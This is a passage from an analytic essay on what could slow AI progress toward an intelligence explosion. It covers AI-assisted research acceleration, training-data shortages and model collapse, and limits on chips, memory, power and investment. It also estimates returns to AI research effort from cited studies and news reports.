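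OpenAI's low success rates are compatible with a large benefit from AI, because a model doesn't need to be reliable to save time. Suppose a model succeeds at half of the tasks that would each take a researcher four hours, and she needs 30 minutes to check each attempt. If she does the failed tasks herself, she spends an average of two and a half hours per task, so she works 1.6 times as fast. The model would still fail a test that requires 80% success on tasks of this length.

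The automation index also fits, though less well. METR dates the acceleration to October 2025, but four months later Claude was still leading almost none of the work. The early gains must therefore have come from AI assisting researchers, or from causes other than AI. METR (2026) had earlier criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it.

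Even the 26% in August could not explain a doubling by itself. If Claude did a quarter of the tasks at no cost and people did the rest as before, research effort would increase at most about 1.8-fold under the weak-link formula with σ = 0.5. Claude must also be speeding up much of the work that people still lead.

### What an acceleration can reveal about the limits

If AI is behind most of the acceleration, the tightest versions of the experiment bottleneck are already ruled out. Under the lower estimate of 1.4, software progress has roughly doubled its pace, and at λ = 0.5 that doubling requires four times the research effort. But if α and σ are both 0.5 and compute for experiments is fixed, effort can never more than double, so automated labour could not have produced even this speedup.

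A looser bottleneck would still fit the evidence. At σ = 0.8, a company could quadruple its research effort with about 34 times the labour, compared with 16 times if there were no ceiling. But the ceiling would limit its pace to four times the original, so after doubling it once, the company could double it only once more.

METR's central estimate would be harder to reconcile with such a ceiling. If the pace of overall progress doubled while compute grew as before, the pace of software progress more than tripled. That would take over ten times the research effort and, at σ = 0.8, more than 7,000 times the labour. Anthropic kept adding chips during the year, so the labour needed would be lower. Still, if the promised analysis or the next public models confirm the doubling, experiments are probably a weaker constraint than a σ of 0.8 implies.

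## Will training data run out?

METR saw no evidence that data would stop Anthropic's progress within 12 months, but the best-known forecast of a shortage extends slightly further. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that developers would be training a single model on the whole usable stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. They extrapolated this from past trends. They did not predict that AI would stop improving then, and thought developers would probably find a way around the shortage.

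### Why bigger models need more text

A model with more parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) can learn more patterns, but it needs more examples to learn them from. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token is about 0.8 of a word. Past experiments suggest that a developer gets the best model for a given amount of compute by using about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so for N parameters and D tokens the compute needed is C = 6 × N × D. Substituting N = D/20 gives

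D = √(20 × C / 6).

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ calculations would call for about 400 trillion tokens. The ideal dataset size grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles each time compute quadruples, which at the recent pace happens every year. The supply of web text grows by only about 3% a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

A developer could also keep the dataset fixed and just enlarge the model. Kim and colleagues tried this with 200 million tokens of web text. With N in billions of parameters, their best single models followed

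loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. On this curve, growing a model from 300 million to 1.4 billion parameters cuts the loss from about 3.60 to 3.47, but no amount of growth can bring it below 3.43. This kind of ceiling on capability causes a true plateau, but it applies only as long as developers can't find more data or learn more from the data they have.

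### When the text would run out

Villalobos and colleagues started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. The average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated that the index contains 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

Epoch AI's researchers then made two adjustments that roughly cancel out. Only 10–40% of web text is good enough to train on, but training on the same text several times can be as useful as having three to five times as much text. This left an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's summary gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

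In 2024, the largest datasets held about 10 trillion tokens, and dataset size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate gives 330 trillion, which is why the forecast centres on 2028. Even if the estimate of usable text were ten times too low, the text would run out only 2.6 years later at the same growth rate. It could also run out sooner, because developers often make a model cheaper to run by keeping it small and training it on more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using five times as many tokens per parameter would bring the shortage forward by about a year.

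Forecasts like this have been wrong before. In 2022, the team first predicted that high-quality text would run out in 2026. According to Fortune (2024), the team later chose a later date partly because researchers had learned to make better use of existing data. No newer estimate seems to have replaced the 2024 one, which Genewein and colleagues still cite.

More human text would not help for long. Private messages and closed social networks might raise the total to 3 quadrillion tokens, but that would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Using them would also seriously violate people's privacy. Paying people to write is even less practical. Ten million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

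### Using the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on repeated data. Training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on new text, but further repetition helped less and less. The 2028 forecast already includes this benefit, so repetition can't postpone the date further unless developers get better at it.

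Kim and colleagues showed that a different training recipe can get more out of the same data. With the usual recipe, too many passes over the data or too many parameters made their models worse, because the models fitted quirks of the training text instead of patterns that hold elsewhere. They fixed this by making the penalty that keeps parameters small about 30 times as strong as usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. With infinitely many, infinitely large models, this combination would reach a loss of 3.17, compared with 3.75 for the usual recipe (lower is better). The usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match that. The best combination they built, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the usual recipe would with 3.75 times as much data.

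If demand for text keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, a one-off 5.17-fold gain would delay the shortage by slightly less than two years. Repetition could postpone it indefinitely only if similar gains kept coming. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that the gain would persist with more data, but their experiments used at most 1.6 billion tokens, about one six-thousandth of the largest datasets of 2024.

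The method may be most useful in fields where good text is scarce. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists medicine, mathematics, high-quality code and languages other than English as examples. Kim and colleagues gave an existing model extra training in mathematics. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, while a single copy trained in the standard way on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%.

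### Text written by models

Models can write far more than people can. In 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Two well-known experiments seem to have conflicting results on whether model-written text is safe to train on.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on real text and had it write a new dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. Later models got worse at predicting the real text and began to produce passages that the first model would never have written. The researchers called this "model collapse".

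When each model trains on the previous model's output, rare material disappears first. If a fact would appear on average once in a model's whole output, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear at all, and then the next model can't learn it or pass it on. Over many generations, the output becomes more uniform.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained models on simple short stories, then compared two ways of using the models' output to train later ones (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, 2024). The models degraded when each new dataset replaced the last, as in the earlier experiment. But when the researchers kept the original stories and added each new dataset to them, every generation did as well as the first or slightly better.

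The training set also grew with each generation, so its size might have explained the result. To test this, the researchers trained models on equally large datasets that contained only synthetic text. These models still got worse, though more slowly. Keeping the original data therefore made the decisive difference. Shumailov and colleagues had similarly found only minor degradation when they kept a random 10% of their original data in each generation.

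A simple mathematical model shows why. In it, each generation fits a straight line to the previous generation's output. Every generation adds some error, and the outcome depends on how quickly those additions shrink.

| Training data for each generation | Errors added | Total after many generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last model's output, always the same amount | 1 + 1 + 1 + … | Grows without limit |
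| Only the last model's output, but more each time | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … | Grows without limit, but slowly |
| The original data and all output so far | at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … | Never exceeds about 1.64 |

Accumulation doesn't always work perfectly. In an experiment with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared. A bigger limitation is that avoiding collapse only shows that synthetic text does little harm, and a developer who is short of text needs it to improve the model. Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that it can. They trained a model on a mixture of real text and text from an earlier model of the same size, and it clearly beat the best model of that size trained on real text alone. The earlier model was trained only on the same real text, so the gain presumably came from using that text better.

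Collapse thus mainly threatens developers who train on the web without checking its contents. Developers can keep the human text they already have, but new human text will be harder to find as models write more of the web.

### Tasks that a program can check

Synthetic data is most useful when something other than the model can check the quality of its output. Reinforcement learning therefore suits mathematics, where a program can check the answers and the model learns to reliably solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, used reinforcement learning to master chess in four hours by playing against itself. AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic data alone.

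In fields like these, the supply of data grows with compute rather than with the number of human writers. Genewein and colleagues extend the idea to answers a model has improved by thinking longer, which is partly why they lean towards calling the data wall a friction.

Somebody still has to create the tasks. Developers call a set of tasks with automatic scoring an environment, and specialist companies build many of these environments. Reed (2026) reports in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an engineer at one supplier, Mechanize, spends a week building an environment to correct a single failure in a leading model. Ten thousand such environments would take about 200 years of engineers' time, but a thousand engineers could build them in ten weeks, and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

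Money is less help when the experts are rare. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for several leading developers, gave the example of specialists in attacking AI systems in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. There are only so many of them to hire, and he warned that companies that go too fast will "just produce slop". (Transformer is a news site about AI, named after the type of network.)

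The cost also depends on how well skills learned in one environment carry over to other tasks. A few thousand environments may cover most of what a model needs if skills carry over well, but if they don't, companies may have to build environments for almost every kind of work.

### Skills that leave no written record

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks public text is the easy part of the problem. Programmers' work consists of text, and much of it is online. For most other work, the internet has descriptions and advice but no step-by-step records of people doing it. A model trained on this material may write persuasively about the board game Dominion and still play it badly. Reed adds that learning from fewer examples doesn't help when there are none.

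He doubts that simulation can fill the gap. Whether a product is good depends on how customers, competitors and others react to it, and a simulator can't contain reactions that haven't happened yet. He thinks AI will become superhuman at most work only after companies have used it widely.

Transformer applies the argument to recursive self-improvement. AI research depends on skills that people mostly haven't written down, such as choosing promising questions, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters. It also depends on chips. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained what they were doing, Reed suspects that AI companies would need months of recordings and that their first attempt to use the recordings would fail. Delays like these could add several years to a rapid takeoff.

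Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, appears in the same article as an optimist about speed. He argued his case at length in September, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Despite the title, he thinks a lack of suitable data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, particularly if skills from reinforcement learning continue to carry over poorly. He is confident about the period after that automation, when AI can improve its own software without needing more chips.

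At that point, he expects automated researchers to develop a method that learns from as few examples as people do, although Davidson admits it is unclear how much progress there has been so far. Such a method may need an idea that nobody has had yet. He argues that learning methods transfer well even when trained models don't. For example, a network trained on chess can't play Go, but the method used to train AlphaZero works for both games. If a method could learn from as few examples as people do, AI companies would need little data for each job. A thousand people recording their work for four months could supply about 300 years of experience.

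The strongest reply to Reed is that researchers can invent and test a learning method without first having data on every job it will eventually learn. But the 300 years of experience would all come from the same four months. An AI could learn from it how to manage a project from week to week, but not whether a ten-year strategy works. Both sides accept that some feedback is slow. Transformer's example is that AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

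### Above the best human work

Companies have improved their data by filtering out poor text and paying experts for good demonstrations. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to create better examples than any that exist. Davidson expects this to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating, because the handicap should be about the same at every step.

Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, which is still an acceleration. But if the handicap grows at each step, so that they take 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 times as long, each takes about 18 months and progress no longer accelerates. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. It might grow, especially if the work becomes harder for people to judge.

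Davidson would be surprised if data shortages made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. This is an informed guess, with some support from recent history. According to Davidson, limited text was already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs in 2025, but reinforcement learning kept overall progress on pace. He had not changed his mind by November, judging by the notes to Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

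Reed and Davidson agree that much of what looks like progress in algorithms may be better data. Algorithms have contributed about a threefold gain in effective compute each year. If better data accounted for half of that gain on a logarithmic scale and then stopped improving, the yearly gain would fall to a factor of √3, or about 1.7. If hardware and investment kept growing at the same rates, effective compute would grow about 6.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold, so growth would clearly slow but not stop.

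### Which shortages could cause a plateau

The kinds of data differ mainly in how quickly developers can replace what is missing.

| Missing data | Fields most affected | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Public human text | General knowledge; medicine; languages with little text online | Slowdown, already under way in pretraining |
| Tasks with automatic checks | Mathematics, programming, games | Higher costs, and little delay while skilled builders are available |
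| Records of skilled work | Chip manufacturing, finance, managing research | Slowdown of months to years, longer if companies refuse to share |
| Results that take years to appear | Ageing, long-term strategy, public policy | Possible plateau within the field |

AI could keep improving in general even if it reached a plateau in one field. For example, an AI that had to wait decades for evidence about ageing could still improve at mathematics, engineering and AI research. A shortage of data could stop general progress for several years only if present reinforcement learning methods ran out of useful tasks, the skills learned through them carried over poorly to other work, and nobody found a method that learns from much less data.

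AI research is the most important case because progress there can help with all the other shortages. Much of it gives quick feedback, such as whether a change makes a program run faster. Choosing which line of research to pursue is harder to learn, because it may take months or years to see that a choice was good. If data delays superintelligence by years, I think a shortage of experience with such choices is a more likely cause than a shortage of text.

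## Can chips, electricity and money keep growing fast enough?

Most ways of making up for missing data, such as simulations, reinforcement learning and longer thinking, need more computing power. The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) concluded that physical limits would probably allow a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by 2030, which is 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and almost exactly what continued fourfold growth would produce. Since then, the supply of chips has stayed ahead of what the trend requires, but memory has become scarcer and investors have begun to doubt that the spending will pay off.

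### The comparison of 2024

The researchers considered four constraints on training, which were power, chips, data and delays in communication between chips. They projected the 2030 supply of power and chips from the plans of electricity companies and manufacturers, and assumed that one AI company could obtain 10–40% of it. They then calculated the largest training run that each constraint would allow if a run could last two to nine months.

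The researchers based their power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training took 4 × 10²⁵ calculations on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips and needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would be 5,000 times as large, but they expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the remaining energy use, and runs to last three times as long. Power demand would therefore rise only about 200-fold (5,000 divided by 24), to roughly 6 gigawatts (GW). They estimated that the best-supplied American company could get about 8 GW by spreading one run over several data centres, which is only a little more than the run would need.

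The last column of the table converts their ceilings into dates, assuming that training runs reach 2 × 10²⁹ calculations in 2030 and grow fourfold a year before and after then.

| Constraint | Supply for one training run in 2030 | Largest run (calculations) | When the trend gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2028–2032 |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20–400 million H100s | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 2029–2032 |
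| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 2029–2035 |
| Communication delay | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 2032–2034 |

The power estimates differ by a factor of 100, but growth of fourfold a year would cover that gap in little more than three years. Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips, though it thought the power supply would be easier to expand than the chip supply.

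### Chips and memory

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would need almost 20 million H100s. If one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to reach about 100 million by 2030. By January 2026 the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. If the total stock also grows about 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 90 million around the end of 2027. Epoch AI sees hints that growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

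AI developers have made up the difference between 2.5-fold and fourfold growth by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If they started from 25% and grew fourfold a year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it within three years. Their growth therefore has to slow by about 2029 unless chip production speeds up. The largest single training runs could keep growing for longer, because final training runs take up only a minority of developers' spending on computing for research, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

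Advanced packaging, which joins a chip's processor to its memory in a single unit, was one of two manufacturing steps that limited the supply of AI chips in 2024. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of Nvidia's chips, planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026. Packaging can't be stopping growth altogether, since shipments of Google's own AI chips, which also need it, rose by about 65% in one quarter of 2026.

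The other was high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that deliver data very quickly. This shortage looks likely to last longer. SK Hynix, which supplies this memory to Nvidia, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). In July, its chief executive predicted that 2027 would be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*).

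TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* points out that a memory maker has an obvious interest in such forecasts, but SK Hynix's customers seem to believe them. Clubic's *Mauvaise nouvelle* reports that 14 large customers have signed contracts for more than half of the company's capacity in 2027 and 2028, and that the company considers its memory practically reserved until 2029 if it counts deals still under negotiation.

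SK Hynix has the money to expand faster. It made an operating profit of 83 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter, but plans to spend only about half that on new capacity in all of 2026. It may be unable to build faster, or it may fear that demand will collapse before the new factories open. If fear is part of the reason, doubts about AI spending are already prolonging the shortage.

### Memory bandwidth and links between chips

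Memory speed limits how fast a model can write, because the processors need the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. If the parameters take up one terabyte and the chips that hold them can read ten terabytes a second, the model can write at most ten tokens a second in any one conversation, however fast the processors are. Serving many conversations at once makes better use of the processors but doesn't speed up any single conversation. This limit matters most for AI agents, which often have to finish one step before they can start the next.

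So far, bandwidth (the rate at which chips can read their memory) has grown faster than processing power. By March 2026, the total bandwidth of all AI chips had been growing 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. A long memory shortage could make bandwidth grow more slowly than processing power, and chips would then spend more of their time waiting for data.

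Training has a different problem, which is delay. Each layer of a network needs the results of the one before, so the chips that share a layer have to combine their results before the next layer can start. In 2024, Epoch AI put the minimum delay at about 110 millionths of a second per layer within a server and 400 millionths in a very large cluster. Larger models have more layers and train on more data, so these delays add up until a run can't finish in nine months. But that would happen only when runs are at least 15 times the size projected for 2030, which would take about two more years if they keep growing fourfold a year.

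Delays between distant data centres would still allow very large training runs. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to travel an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre linking sites across the United States, and each update to the model requires two trips. That allows about 240 million updates in 300 days. At 60 million tokens per update, the model could train on more than 10¹⁶ tokens, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ calculations.

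The capacity of the links is a tighter limit. With a single 2024 network switch, each update to a model with 16 trillion parameters would take five seconds, and the largest feasible training run would be 3 × 10²⁸ calculations. Companies can install many switches and fibres side by side, which raises the limit to at least 3 × 10²⁹ and costs little compared with the chips. A developer that can't get enough power in one place can therefore train a model across several sites.

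### Electricity and construction times

The largest data centres have kept pace with the trend. The record holder in September 2024, Colossus 1 in Tennessee, had the computing power of 100,000 H100s, and the record has doubled every seven months since that site opened, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a single site would have the computing power of 20 million H100s in early 2029. In April 2025, Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 GW of electricity and cost $200 billion. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that Epoch AI expected power to be a bigger problem than chips or capital.

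AI companies can afford their own power plants, so the wait for them is a bigger difficulty than the price. A gas power plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt to build, while the H100s that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. Most of the times in this table come from the 2024 study.

| What is missing | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| More chips at a site that can power them | Less than 6 months to double the size of Colossus 1 |
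| Gas or solar plant | Less than 2 years |
| Electrical transformer | Up to 2 years |
| Power station of more than 3 GW | About 5 years |
| Connecting a new power plant to the American grid | About 5 years |
| Transmission line | About 10 years |
| Memory factory | Several years; one new SK Hynix plant will open in 2030 |

A grid delay of five or ten years could hold up a data centre even if everything else were ready, but companies can avoid much of the delay by building gas or solar plants next to the data centre or choosing sites where power is available. The United States added an average of 25 GW of gas power a year from 2000 to 2010, several times what the largest training run of 2030 would need. Local opposition might still slow construction. The Korea Times' *Big tech earnings to test AI boom amid market turmoil* (2026) reports protests against data centres over electricity bills,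 the strain on the grid and the environment.

Chip factories have no comparable shortcut. *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (Root.cz) reports that SK Hynix's new plant will cost $13 billion. A customer who needs more memory in 2028 can't get it by paying for another plant now. Chips may therefore have replaced power as the harder limit for the rest of the decade. Finished data centres are scarce too. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

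### Who pays

The 2024 study mostly left out whether anyone would pay for all this. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald puts their plans for the full year at $720–740 billion. Bank of America's forecast for the largest cloud companies in 2027 goes as high as $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. If it covers the same companies, that would be an increase of nearly 60% over 2026. If each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power every year, spending has to grow by 67% a year to keep new computing capacity growing 2.5-fold a year (2.5 / 1.5 = 1.67), so even the bank's highest figure would be slightly too low.

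Tech companies can no longer pay for all of their AI spending from their own income. In the third quarter of 2025, Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after their running costs and investments. A year later they were short by $45.2 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which cites the Financial Times. They have turned to lenders and shareholders, who are becoming nervous. The cost of insuring Meta's debt has reached a record, several companies have postponed their stock-market listings, and SK Hynix's share price has halved since the middle of the year.

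AI developers' revenue gives more reason for optimism. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure and had revenue of $1.16 billion. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion and had revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. This spending therefore fell from about 200% of revenue to 55%. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and had revenue of $17 billion, so the ratio has stopped improving, at least for now.

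Anthropic also raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest stock-market debut on record, during a slump in technology shares. About $79.4 billion of that goes to the company, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. That would pay for two years of computing at Anthropic's current rate of spending, but only about 11 months if spending kept growing fourfold a year. The sale fits Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which used Anthropic as its test case and concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

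Anthropic's success doesn't show that the whole industry can cover its costs. At its latest pace, Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the four large companies are investing. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet have nearly $1.7 trillion of orders they have yet to fulfil, but some of these presumably come from AI developers that need investors' money to pay. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic, which buys computing power from them. If investors lost confidence in the developers, the cloud companies could lose orders at the same time as their stakes in the developers lost value.

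### How much of the world's output AI could absorb

Spending on AI can't grow much faster than the economy forever. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. If it is $1 trillion in 2026 and world output is $120 trillion, that is 0.8% of world output. The table shows how many years it would take to reach larger shares if world output grows 5% a year, including inflation.

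| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in computing power bought | 2% of output | 5% of output | 10% of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3.75-fold | 1.0 years | 2.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 1.67-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.9 years | 3.9 years | 5.4 years |

The top row continues the past decade's growth in investment, and the bottom row shows growth just fast enough to maintain the recent growth in chip sales. The world invests about a quarter of its output, so at 5% of output AI would take a fifth of all investment. AI investment would reach that level around the end of 2028 if it grew 2.5-fold a year, and before the end of 2030 at the slower rate. Raising the limit to 10% would add less than a year at the faster rate and about a year and a half at the slower one.

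AI could raise the limit on AI spending by making the economy grow faster, but it would have to do so very soon. Otherwise, spending would eventually grow only as fast as the economy. Each year's spending would then buy about 1.6 times as much computing power as the year before, almost entirely because chips improve.

These numbers at least partly support the sceptics. Toby Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027, though he did not predict a standstill when discussing his work on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026. The limits on developers' share of the world's chips suggest a slowdown about two years later than Ord expects, and the limits on spending suggest one between 2028 and the early 2030s. A fall in investment could bring the slowdown forward to 2027.

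Genewein and colleagues reply that AI would keep getting cheaper even if investment stopped growing. They expect the cost of running a given task to fall at least fourfold a year, so a task that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Far more people could then afford tasks that only the best-funded developers can pay for now.

The reply shows that existing abilities would spread. But cheap copies of today's models would bring superintelligence closer only if many copies could do together what one can't, or if they sped up research. More advanced models may also need much more computing power, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge.

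### Slower growth or none

A shortage of memory or power is likely to slow AI progress without stopping it. Supply still grows during a shortage, though more slowly than buyers want, and high prices encourage manufacturers to expand and customers to use less. The longest delays would affect particular sites or suppliers, and developers can work around many of those delays.

A collapse in investment would be more serious, but it would have to be extreme to stop the growth of computing power. If the world's stock of AI chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year, 60% of it is less than a year old. The following estimates assume that each dollar continues to buy 1.5 times as much computing power every year and that nobody retires old chips. If spending on chips stopped growing, the stock would still grow by 90% in the first year, 71% in the second and 62% in the third. If spending fell by half and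 stayed there, the stock would grow by 45–50% a year. Only a fall of around 90% would bring growth close to zero, with 9% in the first year and 12% in the second.

A real slump would probably be somewhat worse than this, because chip designers would also lose research funding and old chips wear out. AI developers might run out of cash long before their chips wore out, but a surviving company could then buy or rent those chips cheaply. Long-term contracts would also soften the slump at first. By the end of September, Alphabet alone had promised to buy $924 billion of goods and services, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*. General capability would plateau only if the slump lasted for years and also stopped most research on algorithms.

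Losing a critical supplier could stop the growth of computing power much more suddenly. If a war or blockade stopped TSMC's factories in Taiwan, the world would lose most of its new AI chips within months, including Google's, which TSMC also makes. Even with plenty of money, other manufacturers would need years to build factories and learn the most advanced processes. The stock of chips might barely grow in that time, so any further progress would have to come from using existing chips better.

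## Does AI research get harder faster than AI speeds it up?

Using existing chips better means finding better algorithms, and in most fields such discoveries take more and more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much more. They treat the growth of a technology as a product:

growth rate = number of researchers × productivity per researcher.

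If growth stays constant while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Sustaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as much as then.

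But Moore's law didn't stop. Over about 45 years, chip density doubled some 22 times while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. So r, the number of times efficiency doubles each time research input doubles, was about 5. Research can therefore get much harder while r stays far above 1. AI progress depends on whether research gets harder faster than AI can add to the effort.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

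Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind reply to Bloom that companies can copy artificial researchers. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many of them after about 15 months. They say this would cost no more than before, but acknowledge that part of the tenfold growth comes from spending more on hardware. Without that extra spending, effective compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, and the 18-fold increase takes almost two years. They also assume that AI already does research as well as people, and their argument covers the thinking but leaves out the experiments.

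Research effort has had to grow much faster in AI than it did in chips, so the comparison with chips makes the task look easier than it is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and assumes that computing power for experiments has grown about threefold a year. At threefold a year, research effort rises 18-fold in 2.6 years, so the increase that kept Moore's law going for 45 years would keep AI software improving at its recent pace for less than three.

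Copies may also be worth less than additional people. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many agents in parallel solves many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop. *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that agents repeat each other more as a developer puts more of them on the same problem. If a thousand copies tend to have the same ideas, the thousandth adds very little. Naam admits that there are fewer experiments on this than he would like.

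### Estimates of r for AI software

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) does this for several areas of computing, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. It finds that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which puts r above 1. But a headcount leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If computing power grew faster than the headcount, total effort did too, and the true r is lower than this estimate.

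Cunningham and colleagues count both people and machines. They assume that efficiency and effort have each tripled every year, which makes r exactly 1, the border between progress that speeds up and progress that slows down. Other published figures give very different values of r. The table applies the formula to the estimates of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues collect.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r if effort doubles every year | r if effort triples every year |
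|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

One check, using Epoch AI's capability index, supports the estimates in the middle of the table. Across past models, the index has risen by about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute. If better software counts the same as more compute, fourfold yearly growth in compute and threefold yearly growth in software should together add about 16 points a year. The index has risen by 14 to 16 points a year. With the same growth in compute, tenfold yearly growth in software would have raised it by about 24.

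According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted their own economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As Moore's law shows, that doesn't settle whether r is above 1.

### How strong the loop is today

The value of r would decide the outcome if AI did all the research and twice as much efficiency meant twice as much effort. For the present, when AI only helps, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers to get the strength of the loop:

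loop strength = r × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of software efficiency).

If the result is above 1, AI progress would keep accelerating even if the company added no people or chips. Below 1, the loop helps but can't sustain an acceleration by itself. They set r to 1 and the index's gain to 6.5 points each time software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient. For the result to reach 1, each additional point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

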